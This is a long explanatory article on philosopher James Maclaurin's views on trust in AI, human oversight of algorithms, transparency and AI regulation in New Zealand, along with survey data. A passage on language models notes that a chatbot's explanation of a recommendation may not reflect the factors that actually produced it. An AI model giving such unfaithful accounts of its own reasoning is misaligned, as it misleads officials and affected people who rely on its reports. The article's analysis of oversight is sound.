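# James Maclaurin on trust in AI and how to regulate it

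## Who is James Maclaurin, and where has he set out his views on AI?

James Maclaurin is a philosopher of science at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, and director of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy (CAIPP). Since 2017 he has worked on two connected questions: when people have good reason to rely on an AI system, and how New Zealand should regulate such systems. He has written nearly all his longer work on AI with co-authors, usually including a lawyer and a computer scientist. His individual remarks appear in press releases, interviews and talks.

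Sources differ on Maclaurin's current title. As of June 2026, the University of Otago listed him as director of CAIPP, without the word "emeritus", which marks a retired professor. But the university's *Otago Magazine* (2024) introduced him as Emeritus Professor, and *Firms need to discuss AI*, an Otago Daily Times report on a business conference that year, called him both emeritus professor and co-director of the centre. He could be both, since a retired professor can go on running a research centre. The publication list on his university profile stops at 2021, so my best guess is that the page is out of date.

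### From information theory to AI policy

Maclaurin took his master's degree at Victoria University of Wellington in 1994 with a thesis called *Information in Evolution*. The University of Otago describes its subject as the scientific applications of mathematical information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how far a signal reduces uncertainty. His 1998 doctorate, from the Australian National University, was on the metaphysics of biodiversity, and ten years later he and the philosopher Kim Sterelny published a book, *What is Biodiversity?*

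Between 2015 and 2017, Maclaurin co-wrote several papers on evolutionary algorithms, programs that search for a solution by varying and selecting candidates, roughly as natural selection does. He also worked on policy, co-writing an analysis of a tobacco industry campaign against standardised packaging and a paper on tourists' aviation emissions. ACOLA's short biography, *Professor James Maclaurin* (2018), lists among his research interests the process of turning academic research into public policy, which fairly describes most of his later work on AI.

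In January 2017, the New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust that funds legal research, gave $400,000 to a three-year study, the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project. Colin Gavaghan, a specialist in the law of emerging technologies, led it. Alistair (Ali) Knott, a computer scientist who builds models of human language, contributed technical knowledge, and Maclaurin contributed expertise in ethics and the philosophy of science. At the launch, the University of Otago announced four themes: responsibility, transparency, the displacement of jobs, and "machine morality", such as how a driverless car should choose between its passengers and a pedestrian. John Zerilli, a philosopher and lawyer, and Joy Liddicoat, a researcher on human rights and technology, joined the team later.

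### Why government algorithms came first

The project's first phase dealt only with predictive algorithms used by government agencies, not with AI in general. A predictive algorithm is software that estimates the probability of an outcome, such as reoffending, from data about past cases. It finds which features in old records went along with that outcome, then scores a new person on those features. An official or another piece of software acts on the score. In *AI rules and realities*, a 2018 University of Otago magazine feature, Emily Keddell, a social work researcher at Otago, described the logic in child protection as giving the service to families that score as high risk and not to those that score as low risk.

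The team took this direction in response to the government's use of predictive software. In September 2017 reporters asked Maclaurin, Knott and Gavaghan about a risk prediction system at the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state body that insures New Zealanders against injury. The following April the immigration minister suspended a pilot programme that ranked overstayers for deportation, as John Gibb reported in *Chance to lead ethical use of AI*, a newspaper interview with Gavaghan. That month the project's members called for a public agency to oversee predictive software in publicly funded bodies.

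Knott's argument was practical. He told the University of Otago that government departments should be easier to regulate than multinational companies, and that rules for a government's own software could serve as a model for other countries. Gavaghan's reason, given in the University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019), was that people subject to official decisions often have little political or economic power and may have no way of knowing whether an algorithm treats some groups worse than others.

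Maclaurin's own comments in that press release were more positive. He said New Zealand agencies had tended to build their tools in-house, so officials knew how the tools worked, and he wanted agencies to keep doing so. This is an advantage over buying a commercial product whose maker won't reveal how it works. But an agency that understands its own code may still not know how often the predictions are wrong, or for whom.

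### The centre and its agreement with government

The government responded quickly to the call for a watchdog, though it did not do quite what was asked. On 2 May 2018 Clare Curran, the minister for government digital services, announced that she would formalise the government's relationship with Gavaghan's existing law and technology centre at Otago. The university then set up CAIPP, led by Gavaghan and Maclaurin, with Knott as a founding member, according to the University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018). Maclaurin co-signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Internal Affairs on research into the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. Under the agreement, the centre began to examine how ministries and other public bodies used AI, with the aim of developing an ethical framework.

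CAIPP's steering committee included Keddell, the computer scientists David Eyers and Brendan McCane, the political theorist Lisa Ellis, and Tim Dare, an Auckland philosopher who advises the Ministry of Social Development on data ethics. Maclaurin valued the mix of disciplines because, as he told the University of Otago, simple rules seldom suit all the different uses of AI, and people from other disciplines notice problems he would miss. Of the original trio, Gavaghan has since moved to the University of Bristol and Knott to Victoria University of Wellington, though the University of Otago still lists both on the committee.

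The centre had an agreement with the government, but evidence from its first year suggests that this did not stop it from criticising the government. The project's money came from the Law Foundation, not from a ministry. In October 2018, when Statistics New Zealand and the Department of Internal Affairs published a stocktake of the algorithms that agencies were using, Maclaurin welcomed it but listed what it lacked, telling the University of Otago (2018) that a list "is very different from an audit".

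He complained that the stocktake contained almost nothing about accuracy, or about false positives, where the software flags someone it should have passed over, and false negatives, where it passes over someone it should have flagged. He also complained that it didn't compare the pattern of errors across different groups. He asked whether an agency should adopt a tool that leaves the average person better off and a few unusual people much worse off. Much of the stocktake was framed in terms of cost-benefit analysis, which tends to hide that question because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them.

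### What "trust" means, and the ACOLA report

Meanwhile, the Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, had appointed Maclaurin to represent it on an expert group convened by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which brings together Australia's academies of science, humanities, social sciences and technology. Australia's Chief Scientist and the government's National Science and Technology Council had commissioned the group's study. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, and Neil Levy, a philosopher, chaired the group. The report, published in July 2019, has seven named authors and includes material from many outside contributors, so its conclusions can't be attributed to Maclaurin in particular.

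Walsh, Levy and colleagues (2019) devote two of the six key findings in *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* to public confidence. They argue that earning public trust will be critical if people are to accept and take up AI, and that regulation must both inspire trust and limit harm. They suggest public education that covers realistic risks as well as benefits, and a certificate and privacy label for low-risk consumer products, which an independent auditor would review. They would apply existing human rights and privacy rules to the new problems and change those rules only where necessary, but they also want an independent national body to lead on AI.

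They borrow their definition of trust from three management scholars, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Applied to a system or institution, trust is a willingness to rely on it when it could let you down. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify such reliance, whether or not anyone feels trust.

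A driver trusts her satellite navigation app if she follows its directions without checking a map, knowing that a wrong turn could make her miss a flight. The app is trustworthy if its maps are current and its positioning is accurate, even if she dislikes it and never uses it. If the maps are excellent in the city but ten years old in the hills, she would do well to follow the app in the city and read the road signs in the hills. This is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system to the degree that it is reliable for the task at hand.

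The ACOLA chapter on trust looks a bit muddled beside these distinctions. Walsh and colleagues draw on earlier research to list things that lead people to trust automation. Some, such as proven reliability and data security, are also reasons to trust it, but others are not. People feel more trust when they know the company's name, and Walsh and colleagues write that designs which humanise a technology "are more trustworthy". A friendly face may well make people more willing to rely on a robot, but it doesn't reduce the robot's error rate.

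The same chapter attributes both "misuse" and "disuse" of automation to a lack of trust, citing a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. A lack of trust does explain disuse, where people reject a machine that would have helped them. But misuse, in Lee and See's sense, means relying on a machine where it is unreliable, and its usual cause is too much trust. I don't think this undermines the report, whose main concern was whether the public would accept AI at all. But a government that took only this lesson from it would try to raise trust in every AI system, when trust in some of them ought to be lower.

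Maclaurin's own comments that August were more careful on this point. In the Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Human intelligence will be the key* (2019), he hoped that people would feel confident making well-informed decisions about when to share their data, and said that anyone who shared it should know that it would be secure and that the resulting decisions would be fair. He also complained that nearly all of New Zealand's AI research went into developing the technology and hardly any into studying its effects.

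### The record, and whose words it contains

Maclaurin's most closely argued work on AI is in two peer-reviewed papers from 2019, both written with Zerilli (the first author), Knott and Gavaghan. One is about whether people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, and the other is about whether people who supervise a reliable machine keep checking it. Maclaurin also co-wrote two policy reports for the Law Foundation: *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), with Zerilli, Knott, Gavaghan and Liddicoat, and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand* (2021), with Gavaghan and Knott.

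*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, which MIT Press published in February 2021, presents much of the same thinking for general readers. Its chapters cover transparency, bias, legal responsibility, privacy, work and regulation. Zerilli is again the first of seven authors, followed by the legal scholar John Danaher, Maclaurin, Gavaghan, Knott, Liddicoat and Merel Noorman, so neither the book nor any sentence in it should be attributed to Maclaurin alone. The same is true of the views of the panel on AI in health care that he and Knott joined in 2023 at the invitation of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor and the Ministry of Health.

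The university's press releases are useful here because they attribute each remark to a named person. In them, Zerilli in 2018 and Gavaghan in 2019 warned that a "human in the loop", a person who signs off on what the software recommends, can give false reassurance. Maclaurin co-wrote the joint paper that makes the same argument, but his own remarks in the releases were about accuracy, fairness and the merits of building tools in-house.

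His talks cover a wider range. The University of Otago records that he addressed members of parliament on AI and jobs in April 2019 and on "Data Governance in the age of ChatGPT" in June 2023. Between those talks, he gave a philosophy seminar called "Why Work?", which contrasted current fears of losing work with Bertrand Russell's claim that the world does far too much of it. An undated podcast interview, DX Talks' *New Zealand's AI Landscape*, draws on the two policy reports.

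The record of Maclaurin's views on AI is thin after 2022, which is unfortunate because the technology had changed with the rise of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code. The questions he asked in 2018 suit an algorithm that predicts reoffending, because an agency can wait to see who reoffends and count the errors. A chatbot that drafts letters and summarises contracts has no single error rate, and good performance on letters is weak evidence that it will handle contracts well.

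Most of the available accounts of his views on such systems are short and in other people's words. Gordon Tucker summarised a talk that Maclaurin gave to the Dunedin Rotary club in November 2023, but the summary classes chess programs as "general AI", a term that normally means a system with broad human-like abilities, and calls the codebreaker Alan Turing "Nile". Maclaurin is a philosopher who has written about computing for years, so he is unlikely to have said either thing. The Otago Daily Times report from 2024 is more reliable, though it is mostly paraphrase with a few brief quotations.

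## How far should people rely on an AI system and on the person checking it?

The usual safeguard for a predictive algorithm is human oversight, in which a person checks the software's recommendations and can overrule them. This helps only if the person keeps checking. In 2018 Maclaurin said people needed to think about when it works well for humans to act as monitors, giving the self-driving car as an example.

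According to RNZ's *The era of artificial intelligence in New Zealand* (2018), Maclaurin said that a person driving a car reacts in about 0.6 seconds, while a person only monitoring it takes around three. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres in the first case and 83 in the second. He thought the closest comparison to monitoring was teaching a teenager to drive. RNZ gives no source for the two reaction times, so they are more useful as an illustration than as measurements. Gavaghan and Maclaurin make the same comparison in *AI technologies*, an undated slide presentation, under the heading "Belt and braces, or false reassurance?"

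### Why people stop checking

The full argument is in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), which Maclaurin wrote with Zerilli, Knott and Gavaghan. They use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who work with a reliable machine to become complacent, over-reliant or too timid when faced with its outputs. AI researchers also use the phrase for an unrelated problem, the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI.

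They separate four difficulties that a supervisor faces. They take capacity, attention and skill from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, and attitude mainly from later research:

- **Capacity.** If an organisation uses a machine because human judgement isn't up to the task, a human can hardly judge which of the machine's decisions to accept.
- **Attention.** Even a motivated person can't watch a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
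- **Skill.** People who no longer do a job get worse at it, so they are out of practice when they have to take over.
- **Attitude.** As the machine keeps getting things right, its supervisor starts to assume that it always will.

The paper concentrates on attitude. Its evidence comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, mostly in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants. Much of it comes from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They found that practice does not cure complacency, and that briefing people about the risk does not make them less inclined to follow the machine. Adding a second supervisor doesn't help either, since people put in less effort when they share a task. People do become vigilant again when the machine is less reliable.

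Zerilli et al. argue that people cannot stay alert while supervising a machine that nearly always works, and that telling them to try harder will not change this. People do stay alert when a machine fails often, and their inattention does little harm when it almost never fails. The danger is therefore greatest in between, when the machine is good enough that its supervisor stops paying attention but not good enough to be left alone. The paper's example is a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road. Zerilli et al. conclude that, special cases aside, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for a high-stakes or safety-critical decision unless it is significantly better than a human at that decision.

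This condition is less clear than it looks, because the authors treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as the same threshold. They may be the same for an automatic gearbox, but the paper also cites software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. That software was better than the experts but still wrong a quarter of the time. A lawyer who followed it would do better than one who ignored it, but a lawyer who could spot even some of its mistakes would do better still. Checking can therefore still matter after a machine outperforms people.

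### Dividing the work

When a tool doesn't meet the threshold for making a whole decision, Zerilli et al. recommend splitting the decision into parts. The machine alone does the parts it can do almost perfectly. The person does the rest, which should be real work rather than supervision. In many cases the person shouldn't even see the machine's outputs, let alone interfere with them. Where both can do a task about equally well, they can hand it back and forth, which also keeps the person in practice.

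Their model is the claims system that the Accident Compensation Corporation was planning in 2018. The corporation handled about 2 million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. Developers built the new software using 12 million past claims. It would first check that a claim was complete, then try to match it to a known type of accident, then estimate how complex the claim was and how likely it was to deserve acceptance. The software could accept a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, but it couldn't decline any claim, and a member of staff would handle whatever it didn't accept.

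This is a clever design, because the worst the software can do to a claimant is make them wait for a human. But it doesn't entirely remove the control problem. Staff now know that they see only the claims the software didn't approve. An official who treats that as evidence against a claim may start looking for reasons to refuse it.

Some decisions can't be divided neatly between a person and an AI system. For example, a parole board has to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, which is also what a risk assessment tool predicts. Zerilli et al. would allow an imperfect tool here, with great caution, if it draws on information that the board lacks. They worry that as such tools improve, supervisors will become complacent again without anyone noticing. They see some promise in making supervisors accountable for their accuracy, and more in "catch trials", in which someone deliberately feeds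 errors into the system to keep the supervisor alert. They admit that there was little evidence for either.

### What good checking looks like

Complacency is only one way of checking badly. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A complacent checker | 10 | 0 | 90 |
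| A distrustful checker | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| A calibrated checker | 60 | 9 | 49 |

The distrustful checker catches the most errors, but the results are still worse than if nobody had checked. She overturns 170 decisions, while the calibrated checker overturns 69 and the complacent one 10, so an auditor who counted only overrides would think she was the most diligent. The auditor also needs to know how many of the overrides were right, which is the kind of information Maclaurin found missing from the government's 2018 stocktake of algorithms.

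Zerilli et al. describe calibrated trust without using the term. Their definition of the control problem covers undue timidity as well as over-reliance, which implies that the right amount of reliance lies somewhere between the two. They concede that their graph of complacency against reliability doesn't show what a healthy level of dependence on an algorithm would be. They call this gap "the measurement problem", credit an anonymous reviewer with pointing it out, and leave it to other researchers. This is a large omission, because an agency that follows the paper will know that its staff may rely on a tool too much, but not how to tell whether they do.

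### What the experiments have found since

Medicine provides striking evidence of complacency. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

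This fits the control paper, since a short run of good advice was enough to make the readers stop looking properly. But it contradicts Zerilli et al.'s claim that the problem seems to affect experts as much as novices, because the experts here were badly affected, but much less so than the novices. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than one would hope for in a working product, so the size of the drop may not be the same in a clinic.

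A second review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This is a problem for human oversight because agencies most want a second opinion on hard cases.

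Other people err in the opposite direction and reject correct advice. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, including 20.8% where it was right and 9.7% where it was wrong. They still showed a little discernment, since they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice.

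Assuming that overriding correct advice gives a wrong answer, participants would make at least 361 errors over 1,000 such trials, compared with 250 for someone who always followed the AI. They would correct at most 97 of the AI's errors but add 208 new ones.

Changing the interface made participants more deferential to the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Between two versions, the share of correct advice that they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. With an AI that is right three times out of four, this greater deference means fewer errors overall.

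In the control paper, Zerilli et al. argue for imperfect tools because a visibly fallible tool keeps the human engaged. The participants here overruled their tools often enough to suggest they were engaged, but people can be engaged and still be unable to tell when the machine is wrong.

Incentives seem to matter too. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often wrong, and felt more confident about them. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that people already knew or could have worked out. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more. This fits the older evidence on accountability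 that Zerilli et al. cite, but, as in the invented example, overriding the AI more often helps only if people do it in the right cases.

The experiments support the paper's warning that a human signature proves little, but not a general rule that people trust machines too much. Radiologists who had just seen ten good suggestions trusted the AI too much, while the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would have done better to trust it more. An agency can't tell in advance which group its own staff will resemble. It could find out with catch trials, by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary workload and counting both the errors staff catch and the correct decisions they overturn.

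The evidence suggests that explanations don't reliably help a checker decide when to step in. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which explanations increased reliance, while links to sources made it easier for users to reject wrong answers. Users can check an answer against a source, but an explanation may only make the answer sound better.

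### Must a machine explain itself better than a person?

The other 2019 paper by the same four authors, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, is about explanations for a different audience, mainly the people affected by a decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to the demand, common at the time, that nobody should use a neural network for important decisions unless someone can explain its inner workings. (A neural network is software that learns how to make decisions by adjusting a very large number of internal connections.) They cite a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted to hold back any AI with a substantial effect on someone's life until it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions.

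Their first premise is that human decisions are opaque too. Judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but those may not be the real reasons. People act on hunches and unconscious biases, then produce a respectable justification and believe it. The courts don't always make up for this. Appeal judges, for instance, are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

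The second premise is that such reasons are nevertheless good enough for most purposes. The argument for it uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining a thing's behaviour: describing its physics, describing how its parts work together, and treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. It is far easier to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it "knows" the rules and "wants" to win than by tracing the current through its circuits. People also explain themselves to one another in terms of beliefs and goals, and nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing the activity in their brain.

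The third premise is that software can offer something similar, by showing how much weight each factor had or what would have changed the outcome. The paper borrows a car insurance example in which a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She can understand or dispute that without seeing the code.

The authors conclude that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a human or a machine decides. For parole decisions, they want regular independent reviews of performance in either case. For a system that recommends films, certification in advance may be enough.

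The authors still favour a right to an explanation. They would also accept stricter rules on accuracy and bias for machines than for people if machines could do far better on both. The two papers are therefore consistent, since machines should have to perform better than people in high-stakes decisions without having to give better explanations.

Later psychological research gives the first premise some support. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

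### The case for a stricter standard

Critics of the paper have pointed to the Boeing 737 Max, one of which crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the software responded by pushing the nose down. In the language of beliefs and goals, the software "believed" that the nose was too high. That description is accurate but doesn't help an investigator, who needs to know why the designers let the system depend so heavily on one sensor. People can inspect and change the design of software in ways they can't yet do with a brain. The critics infer that people are more responsible for what software does, and should ask more of it. They add that some networks rely on combinations of features, such as arithmetic on the colours of pixels, that don't correspond to any belief a person could state.

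The closest thing to a reply is *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, which Zerilli, one of the four authors, wrote alone and which doesn't address these critics by name. He grants that engineers need to understand a system's design to fix a malfunction. But for judging whether a particular decision was justified, he thinks an explanation is often sufficient if it is brief enough to understand and lets an observer predict what the system will do in other cases.

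His best example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. "It thought snow meant wolf" is a crude summary of what the network computed, but it is enough for anyone to reject the decision.

This works well in the husky case, but less well when nobody yet knows that anything is broken. An applicant who receives a plausible reason for a refusal has no cause to suspect a malfunction, so she has no cause to ask for the deeper explanation that Zerilli would allow her. Zerilli notes that a simplified explanation can name the wrong factor, such as race when the model used age and criminal history. He says such an explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores, but someone preparing an appeal needs to know which factors the model used.

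Another objection is that giving a reason can change how a person acts later. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then hires someone with even less the next day, her colleagues will want to know why. Most people try to avoid that embarrassment by acting on the reasons they have given, so even an invented reason can become a true guide to what the manager will do next. The add-on software usually used to explain a neural network does not change how the network behaves, so a wrong explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices.

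Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, does not dispute the first premise but denies that anything follows from it. He says that humans may be just as opaque as machines, but their opacity is familiar and fairly uniform. A racist official, for example, is likely to be racist in predictable ways. Opaque AI systems learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways. Hill denies that being warier of these systems is a double standard, because he would be just as wary of a new kind of human whose hidden processes were equally varied and unpredictable.

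This is the most persuasive of the objections, because it admits that judges are opaque and still explains why people tolerate it. But it is a stronger argument for testing AI systems than for having them explain their decisions. As Hill himself points out, a fluent account of a system's reasons offers little protection against unfamiliar kinds of failure. A long record of good performance on a narrow task offers more, and the Accident Compensation Corporation's claims software could in principle build one.

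But performance may not be all that matters. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates that duty. On this view, an official who passes on a score he doesn't understand may have wronged the applicant even if the score was accurate. The 2019 paper offers a partial answer, that officials who act on a hunch also fail to consider people properly. That is true, but it is a reason to raise the standard for officials rather than lower it for software.

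Language models make the 2019 argument harder to defend. Zerilli's later defence covers supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and he assumes that these are too simple to have deceptive motives. A chatbot doesn't fit that description. When an official asks one why it recommended refusing a loan, it generates the explanation as it generates any other text, so the factors it mentions may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, confident language will make people more likely to accept wrong advice, although none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

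Zerilli's own standard still suggests a check. A good reason should predict what the system would do in a different case. Suppose the chatbot says the applicant's income was too low. The official can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer is still no, low income was at best part of the reason.

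## What has he said about generative AI, and how does it compare with public opinion?

On 7 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Maclaurin told members of parliament why the usual checks on AI don't fit generative systems. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Data Sovereignty* summarises the talk. People who build a system for one purpose ask where its data came from, whether it is fair, whether anyone can explain its outputs, who oversees it and whether it outperforms a human. He said many of these questions never come up with generative AI because it is so general. Nobody trains a new language model for each problem, and users know little about the data behind the model and have little control over it.

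He is right about the data, because a hospital that buys a chatbot can't curate text that the developer gathered from across the internet. But the hospital can still measure the chatbot's accuracy and fairness for its intended use, for example by comparing its notes on 200 consultations with the doctors' own. The job of testing shifts to the organisations that use chatbots. Each has to test again for every new use, and many won't know how.

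In *AI predicted to add billions to NZ's economy*, an August 2024 episode of the New Zealand Herald podcast The Front Page, Maclaurin added that Siri was already a general system, but it had limited knowledge and made lots of mistakes. The change, he said, was that a general system had become good enough to be useful.

He also borrowed the American academic Ethan Mollick's idea that AI has a "jagged edge" and is "bizarrely good at some things and bizarrely bad at other things". For example, he said AI could pass parts of professional exams more easily than the average lawyer or doctor, but was bad at mathematics. Mathematics has since become one of AI's strengths. Someone who learned in 2024 not to rely on a chatbot for sums had calibrated trust then, but may be too cautious now.

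### From the lab to the office

Most of Maclaurin's other remarks from these years are about AI at work. The University of Otago lists him on a panel on that subject at the New Zealand International Science Festival, with Eyers and one of his doctoral students, Daniel Guppy, but doesn't record what he said. At the Dunedin Rotary club in November 2023, he showed a video in which he seemed to speak fluent Hindi. He had recorded it in English, and AI had imitated his voice and altered his face to match the new words. According to Tucker, he also told the club that universities were setting fewer essays because AI wrote them so well.

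The Business South AI Summit on 25 June 2024 (Otago Chamber of Commerce, 2024) drew about 100 people. Citing a report by Microsoft and LinkedIn, Maclaurin told the Otago Daily Times that nearly 80% of people were using AI at work, often introducing it themselves. He said people found that it got drudgery out of the way but were nervous about its reliability.

The 80% is probably too high for workers in general. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sells AI tools. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 58% of employees intentionally use AI, based on a survey that began five months after the summit.

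But that survey also suggests he was right to draw attention to staff who bring in AI themselves. Fifty-seven percent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Almost half admitted breaking company policy, for example by putting sensitive information into free public tools. Employers can't check whether a tool suits a task if they don't know staff are using it.

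On the podcast, Maclaurin advised firms to do their due diligence, which might lead them to decide against AI. He said that adopting it because everyone else had was "a very risky strategy". He also wanted organisations to be open about using AI, because customers who found out only after something went wrong would think worse of them.

He was more optimistic about the economy as a whole. The interviewer mentioned an Accenture forecast, written for Microsoft, that AI could add about $76 billion a year to New Zealand's economy by 2038. Maclaurin said this sounded low because AI was at an early stage, but he offered no figure of his own. He described OpenAI's five steps for AI: systems that answer questions, systems that reason, agents that carry out tasks, systems that innovate, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI thought AI was only at the first step.

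Reasoning systems and agents are now in ordinary use, but Maclaurin appears to have made no public statement in 2025 or 2026 on whether this has changed his mind. The University of Otago's *AI and New Zealand's next move*, an undated notice for a panel in Queenstown, lists him as moderator but gives none of his views.

### Will jobs change or disappear?

At the summit, Maclaurin said that jobs would change but that he did not fear huge job losses in the short term. On the podcast, he explained that automation usually replaces some of the tasks in a job and seldom the whole job. Whether the worker benefits depends on which tasks are automated. An AI that searches documents before a trial spares a lawyer boring work, but one that took over diagnosis would deprive a family doctor of some of their most valuable work.

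This contrast goes back to his 2021 report with Gavaghan and Knott on jobs and work. In the press release for that report, the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021), he distinguished enabling AI from displacing AI. Enabling AI works alongside people and makes them more productive and perhaps better paid. Displacing AI takes over the high-value tasks and pushes people into low-paid work. A worker displaced in this sense may still have a job, so the forecast that jobs will change more than they disappear is less reassuring than it sounds.

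He recommended that the Rotary club read about what the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the "Turing Trap", which involves a similar choice. In Tucker's summary, machine intelligence can be used to make people more powerful or to try to replicate them. The trap is that people whom machines can replace lose the bargaining power they need to claim a share of the gains.

But the same tool can both enable and displace workers. Suppose AI lets one lawyer search as many documents as five lawyers used to. It has enabled her, but her four colleagues will need other work unless clients now want five times as much searching. Maclaurin's more hopeful example on the podcast was work that nobody does now, such as watching over older people in their homes around the clock, where AI is much less likely to displace anyone.

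The 2021 report's preferred remedy was a shorter working week, which it said would help whichever kind of AI prevailed. Maclaurin argued that AI saves labour, and that office workers in trials had often done as much in four days as in five. Nurses and factory workers can't usually do that, so the government would have to subsidise their shorter week to keep their pay the same. He thought a universal basic income was probably unaffordable.

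The subsidy would be expensive too. If nurses work four days for five days' pay, each hour costs 25% more, and a ward needs 25% more nurses to provide the same cover. The office trials show that some offices can do without a fifth day, but not that AI would cover the cost of one in a hospital. Maclaurin said a key question was whether New Zealand would share in the profits from AI or whether those profits would go to companies such as Google and Facebook. Knott wanted the government to support local AI firms for this reason.

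Maclaurin made his forecast about jobs more than two years ago, so it should now be possible to test it. The unemployment rate alone wouldn't be enough, because firms can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anybody, and workers whom AI has displaced, in his sense, may be working for less. A fair test would track hiring and pay in the occupations that use AI most. Without those figures, his forecast is plausible but unproven, and AI agents make it less safe to assume that AI will take over only isolated tasks.

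New Zealanders have become less hopeful about AI and jobs, though this shows how people feel, not what is happening to employment. In One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026), 17% of respondents chose more skilled jobs as one of the areas where AI could help the country most, down from 23% a year earlier.

### What the surveys ask

The best-known figure on New Zealanders' trust in AI comes from the Melbourne study, which Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey led in collaboration with KPMG, a firm that advises companies on AI. They surveyed an average of about 1,000 people per country between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG's summary of the New Zealand results, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 34% were willing to trust AI, compared with 46% across all the countries surveyed.

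One NZ, a phone and internet company, published a survey in 2026. The research firm Perceptive questioned adults online between 6 and 20 March, weighted the answers to match the census, and gave a margin of error of three percentage points. The most recent figures on use come from InternetNZ, the non-profit body that manages .nz web addresses. Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026) report them in an article on responsible AI but don't give the sample size or question wording.

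| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Result for New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and Melbourne | Over 48,000 in 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI | 34% willing |
| One NZ | 1,001 in New Zealand | Trust in four types of organisation to use AI "ethically and responsibly" | 12% to 17% had high or complete trust, depending on the type |
| One NZ | The same 1,001 | Contact with AI-powered services in the past 12 months | 76% had some |
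| InternetNZ, from Lensen and colleagues | Not given | Use of AI tools in the past year | Nearly 80%, with over half using them at least weekly |

These questions differ because One NZ asked about trust in organisations, not in the accuracy of AI. Someone may think that a chatbot gives good answers and still not trust an overseas company with her data. Of those surveyed, 51% had little or no trust in large multinationals' use of AI. One NZ's figure for AI use is also broad because it includes film recommendations and a bank's customer service chatbot. Only 50% of people said they had used an assistant such as ChatGPT.

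The surveys support Maclaurin's remark that people find AI useful but worry about its reliability. In the KPMG summary, 69% reported greater efficiency and less time on repetitive tasks, the most common benefit. But in One NZ's survey, 70% of people who had dealt with an AI service had experienced at least one problem with it, and 31% had received incorrect or misleading information.

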